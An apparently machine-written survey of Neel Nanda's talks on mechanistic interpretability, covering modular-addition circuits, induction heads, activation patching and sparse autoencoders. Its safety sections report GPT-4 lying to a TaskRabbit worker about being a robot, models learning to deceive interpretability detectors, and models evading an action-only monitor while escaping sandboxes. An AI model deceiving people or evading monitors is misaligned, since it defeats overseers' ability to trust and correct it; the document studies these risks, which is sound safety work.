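# Neel Nanda's talks introducing mechanistic interpretability, 2022 to 2025

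## Neel Nanda, the recorded talks, and what mechanistic interpretability is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithms a trained neural network has learned, using its internals. Neural networks learn from data, so engineers can build one that translates French or writes software without knowing how it does either. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has introduced the field to many audiences since early 2023, including effective altruists, algorithms researchers, machine learning workshops and people training to work on AI safety. Over those years he changed his mind about what the field could achieve.

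Nanda finished a degree in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 2020 and did several research internships. He then joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked under Chris Olah on reverse-engineering language models. When Daniel Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2023), he was doing independent research and was about to join DeepMind. In *About Me*, Nanda says the main goal of his work is to reduce existential risk from AI. He also mentors researchers through MATS, an AI safety training programme formerly called SERI MATS.

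### The recorded talks

Three of the talks are available as full transcripts. Nanda gave one at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference, in 2023. He gave the other two, *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) in Vienna and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) in San Diego, at the Alignment Workshop, a series of meetings for AI safety researchers. In the San Diego talk, he sets aside full reverse engineering in favour of work with measurable results on safety problems.

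The other talks are less well documented. The abstract for Nanda's Google seminar, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), describes an overview of the field and its most promising open problems. The abstract for *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes an assessment of the technique after a year of heavy use. For *Open Problems in Universality*, also at NeurIPS, the only record is a title and a half-hour slot in the programme. Video listings are the main record of the SERI MATS talk, *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and the EAGxVirtual talk, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The slides for another talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability & Mathematics*, give no date or venue.

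The 2022 recordings on Nanda's list of posts, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, start in October and are mostly walkthroughs of research papers. The earliest dated talk to an audience seems to be from a weekend hackathon that Alignment Jam (2023) ran in January 2023.

| Date | Venue | Audience | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Alignment Jam hackathon | Hackathon entrants | Live stream |
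| Undated | SERI MATS | Trainee AI safety researchers | Video (87 minutes) |
| May 2023 | EA Global London | Effective altruists of very mixed technical background | Full transcript; video (53 minutes) |
| 20 June 2023 | Google Algorithms Seminar (Google TechTalk) | Algorithms researchers | Abstract; video (55 minutes) |
| 2023 | EAGxVirtual | Effective altruists, online | Video (51 minutes) |
| Undated, after GPT-4 | *Mechanistic Interpretability & Mathematics*, venue unknown | Unknown | Slides; video (57 minutes) |
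| July 2024 | Alignment Workshop, Vienna | AI safety researchers | Full transcript with questions |
| December 2024 | NeurIPS workshop "Interpretable AI" | Machine learning researchers | Abstract |
| 14 December 2024 | NeurIPS workshop "UniReps" | Machine learning researchers | Title and time only |
| 2025 | IASEAI 2025 | Conference on safe and ethical AI | Unconfirmed |
| Posted November 2025 | MATS (two talks) | Trainee AI safety researchers | Video |
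| December 2025 | Alignment Workshop, San Diego | AI safety researchers | Full transcript |

### The field and its vocabulary

In Vienna, Nanda gave the field's core hypothesis, which is that models learn algorithms people can understand because such algorithms help them predict well. He added that nothing in training rewards a model for making those algorithms legible, so researchers have to make them legible without falling for a neat but false explanation.

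Nanda usually compares mechanistic interpretability to recovering source code from a compiled program. A programmer writes source code with named variables and functions, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that runs but has lost most of the visible structure. A reverse engineer works backwards from the binary. In a neural network, the learned numbers correspond to the binary and the algorithm corresponds to the source code. The comparison is imperfect because nobody wrote source code for the network. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs improve, so there is no original to check a reconstruction against.

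On AXRP, Nanda called the definition of the field "an annoyingly fuzzy question", but he set a high bar for success. He wanted to know which algorithms a network uses to turn its input into a series of intermediate results and then an output. The main goal is to understand a single saved copy of a trained network, even if that takes a great deal of time. Understanding how training produced the network is secondary, though he expected studying the finished network to help explain that too.

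A few terms recur in all the talks. A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, so they change from input to input. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number, typically a weighted sum followed by a simple rule such as "replace negative values with zero". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is French". A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation.

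At EA Global, Nanda illustrated circuits with an image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to parts of a car. A later neuron detects cars because the weights from those neurons make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Here a neuron corresponds to a feature, which is convenient, but later work on superposition showed that networks often store features differently.

### Addition modulo 113

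Nanda opened both the EA Global talk and the Vienna talk with the same case study. It comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a paper on which he was the main researcher. The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 100 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

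The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. Its input is a, b and an equals sign. A lookup table called an embedding turns each number into a vector of 128 values. Four attention heads then copy information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. A block of 512 neurons processes the combined information, and a final matrix converts the result into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The highest-scoring answer is the network's output.

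There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest as a test. It soon got every training question right but did badly on the others, as one would expect of a network that had memorised its training data. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the same data, test accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of late, abrupt generalisation in 2022, called it grokking. The slides of *Mechanistic Interpretability & Mathematics* list five explanations that other researchers had proposed, including a random walk through possible solutions and weights that are too large. Nanda bet that reverse-engineering the finished network would settle why grokking happens.

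The first clue came from published work in which other researchers had plotted the embedding and found circles. Nanda's co-author Tom Lieberum had also noticed periodic patterns inside the network. The Fourier transform is the natural tool for periodic patterns because it rewrites a sequence of numbers as a sum of waves. For 113 numbers, those waves have 56 distinct frequencies. Training changes the embedding from a random mixture of all 56 to one made almost entirely of six.

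Nanda said in Vienna that there were six frequencies, which is right for the embedding, but the later parts of the network make significant use of only five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. The task does not require five. When they trained four more networks from different random starting points, each ended up with three or four key frequencies, and the particular frequencies varied too.

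Each frequency k corresponds to an angle w = 2πk/113, and the network treats the number a as a rotation by wa around a circle. Rotating by wa and then by wb is the same as rotating by w(a+b). Since 113 steps of size w make a whole number of full turns, numbers that differ by 113 land on the same point, and the circle does the "modulo" part for free. The network carries this out in four steps:

1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at each key frequency.
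2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together according to the standard trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the final matrix computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants in the weights, so this step needs only a weighted sum.
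4. The same matrix adds up the results across the key frequencies to give the score for c.

In Vienna, Nanda skipped over the end of this procedure as "slight voodoo", but that part produces the answer. In the 50 + 100 example, a+b−c is 113 when c = 37, so the angle is a whole number of turns at every frequency and every cosine equals 1, its maximum. If the five frequencies count equally, the score for 37 is 5. A single frequency would barely separate 37 from the closest wrong answers. At k = 14, for example, 45 gets 0.998, but it gets −0.990 at k = 35, and its total over all five frequencies is only about 1.4.

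Step 2 is the awkward one for a network because it needs multiplication, and most of what a network does is weighted addition. Attention supplies some of the multiplication, since a head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight that also depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that in two of the four heads, both factors are waves of the same frequency, so their product contains the terms needed for the identities. The other two heads seem only to make the waves larger.

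### The evidence for the algorithm

A reader could reasonably suspect that this is a pretty story imposed on a pile of numbers. Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence against that:

1. Periodic structure turns up everywhere. Attention patterns and neuron activations rise and fall in regular waves as a and b change. Nanda treats this as a strong hint and no more.
2. The weights themselves contain the steps. The map from neurons to scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and the remainder is under 0.55% of the map's size. The neurons' activity along those directions matches cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained.
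3. Most individual neurons have the form that the algorithm predicts. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation.
4. Deleting things has the predicted effect. Removing any one key frequency from the scores does clear damage. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduces the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%.

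The deletions matter most, since a formula can fit a network's activations closely and still miss what produces the answers. When the researchers kept only the neuron activity outside the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing blindly among 113 answers. The 70% improvement that Nanda likes to mention in talks is small in absolute terms, because the network already had the answers right and the loss fell only from about 2.4 to 0.7 ten-millionths. It still shows that the discarded material was noise, as the algorithm implies.

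The paper's abstract describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. This is a slight overstatement, because 79 neurons fit the formula less well and the five cosine terms leave about 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. But the network does better without that unexplained part, so it seems unlikely to contain an important mechanism.

### What happened while test performance looked flat

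Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it throughout the training run, using two measures. To calculate restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the network's scores, which shows how well the Fourier algorithm works at each point in training. To calculate excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and tested the network on the training questions, which shows how well it does from memory alone.

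During about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorises and does not use the key frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary loss on both training and test questions barely changes. But excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is gradually switching from memory to the Fourier algorithm, even on questions it already answers correctly. From 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrink sharply, the memorised material disappears, and the test loss collapses only at this stage.

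So the network had a working general method well before it showed in the test results. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up that Nanda co-wrote, attributes the delay to leftovers from memorisation, which act as noise and badly hamper the general algorithm. The test results improve suddenly mostly because the network removes these leftovers.

The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling all the weights towards zero. Both methods answer the training questions, but the Fourier method does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they trained without weight decay or some similar constraint. The delay also vanished with enough training data, and training and test loss fell together. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) builds on this explanation by describing a competition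 between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and proposes that no other kind of circuit matters much for the loss in modular addition.

This explains the jump after the fact. As the paper mainly uses them, the two measures rely on the frequencies found in the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### What one toy model can show

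In Vienna, Nanda concluded that mechanistic understanding is possible in at least some contexts. The case supports this modest conclusion well. Training rewarded the network only for correct answers, the network learned a trigonometric method that nobody had suggested, and people then recovered that method from its weights. At EA Global, Nanda said that most machine learning researchers would call any such attempt doomed, but one clear success is enough to refute the strongest version of that view.

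Nanda and colleagues found variants of the algorithm in all five of their main training runs, and in transformers with other depths and other prime moduli. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric structure in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, after it had learned to add numbers presented as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes Fourier solutions to modular addition as common, and uses them to design networks meant to skip the memorising phase.

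However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn modular addition by an algorithm that does not depend on these identities. Someone who has decoded one network therefore can't assume that a differently built one uses the same algorithm for the same task. *A Toy Model of Universality* points out that Fourier transforms are peculiar to this task, and it had to generalise the method before applying it to other operations, such as combining permutations.

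This network is very different from a language model. Researchers can run it on every possible input, the correct answer has an exact formula, and one circuit performs the whole computation. None of this is true for ordinary text. Analyzing even this network took a lot of manual effort, and Nanda and colleagues thought that larger models would require automated methods.

After the Vienna talk, Lauro Langosco asked whether Nanda had ever tried to falsify the hypothesis that networks have understandable structure. Nanda answered that this is very hard, because when researchers fail to understand a network, it may lack such structure or the failure may be "a skill issue". He had no good test, and said that people would have to keep trying and see how far they got. A success like modular addition therefore supports the hypothesis, but it is unclear how many failures, or what kind, would count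 against it.

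## 2022 to 2023: open problems and the case for AI safety

At the end of 2022, Nanda began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts listing research questions for people new to the field. The posts cover nine areas, including tiny language models, image classifiers and agents that learn by trial and error. Nanda graded each problem by difficulty. An A problem should take a beginner with some preparation between a few days and two weeks. A C problem could fill a two- or three-month internship, and a D problem is an ambitious idea that still needs a plan.

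He gave two reasons for working on these problems. The first was safety. A model may do a task well because its goal is to help people or because it is deceiving them, and its performance looks the same either way. The second was scientific. Programs such as GPT-3 could write fluent English, but nobody knew how to write such a program by hand, and he wrote, "It offends me that this is the case."

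Nanda also gave at least one recorded talk in 2022. That November, two months before his talk at the January 2023 hackathon, he spoke at the start of a weekend hackathon that Alignment Jam (2022) ran online and at five sites. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* links to an hour-and-a-half recording, but there seems to be no transcript, so the evidence for how he framed the field in 2022 is mostly written.

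The best spoken record from this period is his talk at EA Global London in May 2023. The organisers expected about 1,500 people at the conference (*EA Global 2023 applications are now open*). Nanda said the talk was partly an advert for the 200 problems. He built it from separate case studies, each with its own open problems, so anyone who got lost could rejoin at the next one. After modular addition, the case studies move towards real language models.

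### Induction heads

A language model predicts the next token, which is roughly the next word. Text often repeats itself, so it helps to check whether the current token has appeared before and predict whatever followed it last time. Nanda used his own name as the example. A model is normally unlikely to predict "Nanda" after "Neel", but it should if "Neel Nanda" has already appeared three times in the text.

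Two attention heads in different layers carry this out:

1. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Nanda" now also holds the information that "Neel" came just before.
2. When "Neel" appears again, the head in the later layer attends to positions that hold the information "Neel came just before". This leads it to "Nanda", and it raises the score of "Nanda" as the next token.

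The later head is called an induction head. It relies on information that the earlier head has already moved, so the circuit normally needs two layers. Nanda and his former colleagues at Anthropic found it in models with two layers of attention and nothing else.

The trick works for names that never appeared in training, since it depends only on the repetition. Nanda used this as evidence against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that learn only statistical correlations. A case study he skipped for lack of time also counts against this view. In it, a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello learns to represent the board. These examples refute the strongest version of that view, but they don't show how much of a large model's behaviour comes from such clean algorithms.

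Nanda cared about induction heads mainly because of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Models predict better with context from as far as three pages back, though such distant text is less obviously useful than the current sentence. They acquire much of this ability abruptly, in a narrow window of training, and induction heads form in the same window.

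The timing could be a coincidence, but Nanda and his Anthropic colleagues had stronger evidence from changing the architecture. Models that could not form induction heads did not show the abrupt improvement, but they did when a small change let them form the heads. The team saw the link between the heads and in-context learning in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda had recently found induction heads in Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model.

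He cautioned that "induction head" sometimes means a head that follows the two-step algorithm above and sometimes means any head that behaves as if it did. He thought the two were similar but said it was "not completely obvious" that they were the same. Researchers had traced the algorithm in tiny models, but the evidence from large ones was mostly behavioural. He also warned that real heads do messier things alongside the simple copying.

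### Activation patching and backup heads

The older way to test whether part of a network matters is to delete it, usually by setting its activation to zero, and see how much worse the model performs. Nanda called this coarse. If a neuron's activation is always about five and later layers rely on that, setting it to zero may severely damage the model's performance even if the neuron carries no information about the task.

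Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another input instead. To find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, then repeat for other places in the network.

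The answer to both prompts is the name of a city, in English, with a capital letter. The parts of the network that handle these shared features should do much the same thing in both runs, so swapping them should have little effect. If swapping a part changes the answer a lot, that suggests the part carries information about the landmark.

The choice of measure matters too. Nanda recommended log probability over plain probability because separate parts of a network often add to an answer's score independently. Suppose that "Paris" starts with log-odds of −5 and that three parts each add 1:

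| Parts patched in | Log-odds of "Paris" | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0.7% | −5.0 |
| Any one | −4 | 1.8% | −4.0 |
| All three | −2 | 11.9% | −2.1 |

Each part alone adds only about 1.1 percentage points, while all three together add 11.3. A researcher who patched them one at a time and looked at probability would conclude none of them did much. In log probability, one part adds about 1.0 and all three add about 2.9, so the separate effects nearly sum to the joint one. Log probability is less useful when an answer is already close to certain, because it has almost no room to rise. Nanda said the field needed something like a textbook on such choices and asked anyone in the room with a background in causal inference to help.

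His main example of these methods was *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model correctly predicts "Mary". The researchers traced this to a circuit of about 25 attention heads. They also found that when they deleted some crucial heads, heads in later layers, which Nanda called backup heads, changed their behaviour to compensate.

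Backup heads make deletion tests misleading. If a head adds 3 to the score of "Mary" and later heads restore 2 of that when it is deleted, the score falls by only 1. A small drop could therefore mean either that the head does little or that other heads have compensated for its loss.

At the November 2022 hackathon, Lucas Jun Koba Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil checked whether this compensation was an artefact of how researchers delete heads. They interfered with the heads in several ways and saw a similar effect each time. They also found "backup backup heads", which Nanda called hilarious and fascinating in his comments on the project.

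This is partly why he wanted researchers to understand more circuits in detail. A researcher with a new, faster technique could try it on a known circuit and see whether it gave the right answer. Nanda wanted at least 20 such circuits and thought the field had about five.

### What the audience could work on

Nanda attached problems to each case study. Most were small enough for one person to start on:

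- Train a small model on an algorithmic task, as with modular addition, and work out how it does it.
- Pick a neuron in a language model, guess what it responds to, and write inputs designed to prove the guess wrong. One neuron seemed to represent French, but Nanda did not think anyone had proved it.
- Say anything interesting about a one-layer language model, such as how it predicts "Prize" after "Nobel Peace".
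- Find out whether further training on a narrow task builds new circuits or only strengthens and weakens old ones.
- Give a small network many on/off inputs, with at most two on at once, and train it to report for every pair whether both are on. See how it copes with too few neurons. This bears on superposition, which Nanda called one of the field's most important open problems.
- Explain how backup heads work, and find a way to detect them.
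- Run an existing program for automatic circuit discovery on new tasks, and try to break it or speed it up.

These problems are questions about how networks work, and few of them mention safety. Nanda argued that safety work would eventually need the answers. In July 2024 he added a note to the written version calling the list fairly out of date, partly because it did not cover sparse autoencoders. In 2025 he was among roughly 30 researchers from 18 organisations who published a new review of the field's open problems.

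### Why outputs might not be enough

Halfway through the talk, Nanda turned to why any of this matters for AI safety. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can only train and test a model on what they can measure, which is mostly its outputs.
2. A sufficiently capable model that tells people what they want to hear can produce the same outputs as one that is actually aligned with their interests.
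3. Training therefore can't reliably favour the aligned model, and passing every test doesn't show which kind of model the developers have.
4. The two models differ in how they arrive at their outputs, so someone has to look inside.

Nanda used GPT-4 to illustrate the problem. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had GPT-4 try to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Nanda did not think GPT-4 was close to human-level AI, but he took this as a sign that looking at inputs and outputs was already not enough.

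The example shows that a model can deceive someone, but it supports the case for interpretability less than it seems to. The testers had asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. They could therefore see the lie by reading that text, without any interpretability.

That kind of check has since become less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. This supports Nanda's premise, although the models were following instructions, so the results show an ability to hide things rather than an inclination to do so. The institute also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible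 reasoning, so the gap Nanda described remains.

Nanda was most excited about auditing models before release. He imagined a lab that had built a human-level AI and kept it secure. The AI behaved well in every test, including ones designed to look like a chance to seize power. He would not be comfortable releasing it, because it might just be very good at appearing aligned. But he also thought it unreasonable never to release such a model, since somebody less well-intentioned would eventually release one, even if the first lab had a five-year lead. An audit of the model's internals could supply evidence that behavioural tests can't. A related idea was to extract what a model internally represents as true, so that people can compare it with the model's answers. Nanda described the first experiments on this, by Collin Burns, as "very, very initial and janky".

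He described several other routes from interpretability to safety:

- **Better alignment methods.** Researchers struggle to tell whether a training method has made a model aligned or only better behaved. A reliable audit would give them feedback.
- **Feedback on reasons.** The people who rate a model's answers during training could also look at why it gave them, and reward the right answer only when it came from the right reasons.
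- **Evidence for sceptics.** Many people who make decisions about AI doubt that misalignment is a serious problem. Nanda thought that a clear demonstration of deception inside a real model might persuade those whom conceptual arguments do not.
- **Firmer concepts.** Goals, planning and situational awareness are claims about what happens inside a model, but alignment researchers had mostly discussed them without much data.

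Nanda pointed out a danger in feedback on reasons. The more developers optimise a model against an interpretability tool, the more likely the tool is to break. If training penalises a model whenever a detector finds deception, the model can improve its score by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way that the detector misses. He thought the tools might or might not eventually be good enough to withstand this, and said that nobody was really checking.

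He also said that basically all of these routes depend on the field getting better, because "we're just not very good at mechanistic interpretability". He makes a good case that behavioural tests miss something, but he doesn't establish that reverse engineering can find it. An audit that finds no deception is reassuring only if the tools would have detected any that was there. Nobody could claim that in 2023, when about five circuits were well understood.

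Nanda seems to have adjusted the emphasis for other audiences. In the abstract for his Google seminar a month later, he mentions safety only briefly, as the hope of making powerful systems "safer and more steerable". The rest covers technical topics, including causal methods, superposition and model editing. The abstract may not accurately reflect what he said in the seminar.

### Advice to newcomers

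Nanda told people who wanted to try the field to start writing code. He thought it a mistake to spend two months or more reading papers first, since an experiment on a small model can give feedback within minutes. About 20 hours should be enough to find out whether they enjoy the work. He also urged them to find collaborators, because beginners often form beautiful but wrong hypotheses and need someone to point out the errors.

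At the hackathon, for example, Alex Foote built a tool that trims a passage to the shortest text that still activates a given neuron. Nanda loved the idea but spotted a flaw. In a GPT-style model, a neuron's activation at one word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so trimming later words is uninformative.

The rest of his advice was less conventional for a room of effective altruists, who tend to choose careers by expected impact. He said that many of them got stuck trying to find the single most important research question, and told them to pick a problem that felt fun. His "hot take" was that effective altruists often care too much about theories of change, meaning accounts of how research would lead to a good outcome. He thought the best science often came from curiosity and a rigorous attempt to understand at least one model. By December 2025, Nanda was arguing for research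 tied to concrete safety goals.

This advice is in some tension with the rest of the talk, because Nanda had just spent several minutes on theories of change. He defended it by arguing that all of the theories depended on a better basic understanding of networks, so it hardly mattered which one a newcomer preferred. That is reasonable if basic progress helps each of them about equally, but he gave no evidence that it does.

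Nanda also asked whether too many people were going into mechanistic interpretability and answered "obviously no". He wanted ten times as many people in every area of alignment, and ten times as many areas. But he had noticed that effective altruists tended to favour his field, and he had recently turned away some of about 70 strong applicants for his mentoring at MATS. He said that anyone who found interpretability thrilling should pursue it, while people who were torn had a slight reason to choose something else.

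### How people responded

There is little evidence of how audiences received these talks. At EA Global, Nanda polled the room during his talk. Most people seemed to have some idea of what mechanistic interpretability was but not to be comfortable with it, and enough of them knew about transformers that he skipped his introductory slide. After the first case study, so many said they were following that he decided to speed up. The transcript records his reactions to the polls but not the counts, and people who are lost may not want to admit it.

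The 70 applicants had each completed a research task meant to take 10 to 20 hours, which suggests serious interest. But applications had closed before the talk, so the talk can't have prompted them. Video listings show about 4,800 views for Nanda's Google seminar and 3,600 for the SERI MATS talk, but not who watched or what they did next.

Of the 147 people who signed up for the November 2022 hackathon, 28 answered a survey afterwards. Their average estimate of the chance that they would work on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. The respondents had chosen to spend a weekend on the subject, and the survey can't separate the effect of Nanda's introduction from the effect of doing the research.

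The influence of his writing is easier to trace. Calvin University listed the 200 problems among the introductory readings on a course page, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes his posts as among the most accessible introductions to the field.

When Nanda published the EA Global talk online, he was fairly satisfied with it but warned that the format made him feel pressure to make a messy field sound "clean, nicely packaged, and somewhat optimistic". He added that the whole project might be doomed. One attendee replied that they had arrived knowing very little, left excited about working in the field, and had been looking into it since. Their PhD was on fluid mechanics and turbulence, and they had been surprised to find similar ideas in interpretability.

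## 2024 to early 2025: sparse autoencoders, from hope to test

Nanda spent the second half of his July 2024 talk in Vienna on a newer technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which turns a model's activations into a long list of candidate features. SAEs were the main focus of his interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to a progress update from the team, its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them. By March 2025 the team had tested SAEs on a practical task and made them a lower priority.

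### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

To study a large model, researchers need to break it into parts that make sense on their own. Nanda said early researchers in the field had hoped neurons would be those parts. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. His example was a neuron that responded to poetry, card games and poker.

The best guess at the time was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activations are roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. Nanda called this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. The direction for "king", for example, would be roughly "male" plus "royalty".

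Suppose a model has two neurons but has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can represent them as directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Active features | Raw readings of A, B, C | Readings after removing negatives |
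|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the scheme works perfectly. With two, each is read at half strength, and with three, they cancel out. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. Nanda thought most features were rarely active, since royalty, for example, is irrelevant to most text. Real networks also have far more room for features than this example, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

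The first neuron in this example has an activation of 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so it responds to all three. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that other things do too. For example, two features could lie along the diagonals of the plane, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They are perpendicular and don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. The distinction between observing polysemantic neurons and explaining them by superposition became important in 2026.

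### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations, x, as a combination of a few entries from a long list:

1. It computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list f is usually much longer than x. Researchers call its entries latents, and they hope that each one matches a feature.
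2. It computes a reconstruction of x, x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent.
3. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large values of f, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The penalty is needed because many different lists can give the same reconstruction. In the example above, A, B and C add up to zero, so f = (1, 0, 0) and f = (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the activations for A exactly. The penalty is λ for the first list and 4λ for the second, so it favours the first, in which only A is active. An SAE with the right directions can still reconstruct activations badly. If A and B are both active and the SAE uses the simple readings in the table, it gets f = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and recovers only half of x.

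Some SAEs, including those in DeepMind's later tests, penalise the number of active latents rather than their size. No version of the penalty rewards latents for being understandable to people. As Nanda explained, the hope is that training for sparsity alone will happen to find an interpretable answer, if there is one.

### The evidence that Nanda offered

Researchers had already trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Nanda picked out three results. The first was a latent that fires on both unsafe code and pictures of browser warnings about unsafe websites, which suggests it tracks an idea rather than particular words.

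The second was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which Anthropic had increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When someone asked about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. Nanda took this as good validation that SAEs find real structure. The example shows that the latent affects what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally computes with that latent as a unit, since other directions that make the model more likely to talk about bridges might have a similar effect.

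In the third result, Sam Marks and colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. When they deleted the gender-related latents, the classifier relied less on gender. This looked like a practical use, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks later said this made him less confident that the method would work on harder cases. He still thought the principle was sound, because deleting latents can remove a known bias when nobody has labelled data that isolates it.

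Nanda was optimistic but said none of this was proof. He wanted to know whether SAEs would help with real problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks, whether they could find whole algorithms at scale, and how to tell a good SAE from a bad one. He also wanted people to try to break them "before we go too hard on this". His team was about to release hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download, partly so outside researchers could do this work.

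SAEs already did badly on one measure of quality. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that converting the drop in performance to computing power was difficult and that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs, but he guessed that they could be useful anyway.

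### Questions from the audience

The four questions after the talk are the best record of how other safety researchers received it. Lauro Langosco asked about falsifying the field's core hypothesis, and Nanda gave the example of his own failed project on how models recall facts. He blamed the failure on superposition and thought SAEs might now make progress. That is a sensible way to do research, but it treats each failure as a reason to build a better tool.

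Apparent successes can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to studies in which SAEs and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. The explanation of modular addition passes a simple check of this kind, because the few dominant frequencies appear only with training. An SAE latent with a convincing label needs a similar comparison.

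Nandi Schoots asked which widely accepted assumptions would probably turn out to be false. Nanda thought it extremely plausible that the linear representation hypothesis was only partly true, although he had seen no evidence of important non-linear structure. He added that interpretability might not scale or might not be good enough to matter. He was also "pretty skeptical" of colleagues who hoped for guarantees as strong as a mathematical proof, and saw interpretability as one more source of evidence.

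This answer was candid, since SAEs depend on linearity, but it left out a separate assumption, that the directions will mean something to people. Lewis Smith, a member of Nanda's team, distinguished the two assumptions when discussing his essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A network could store everything as directions and still use features that people find very hard to understand. By March 2025, Smith, Nanda and their colleagues said they did not know whether a true set of concepts existed.

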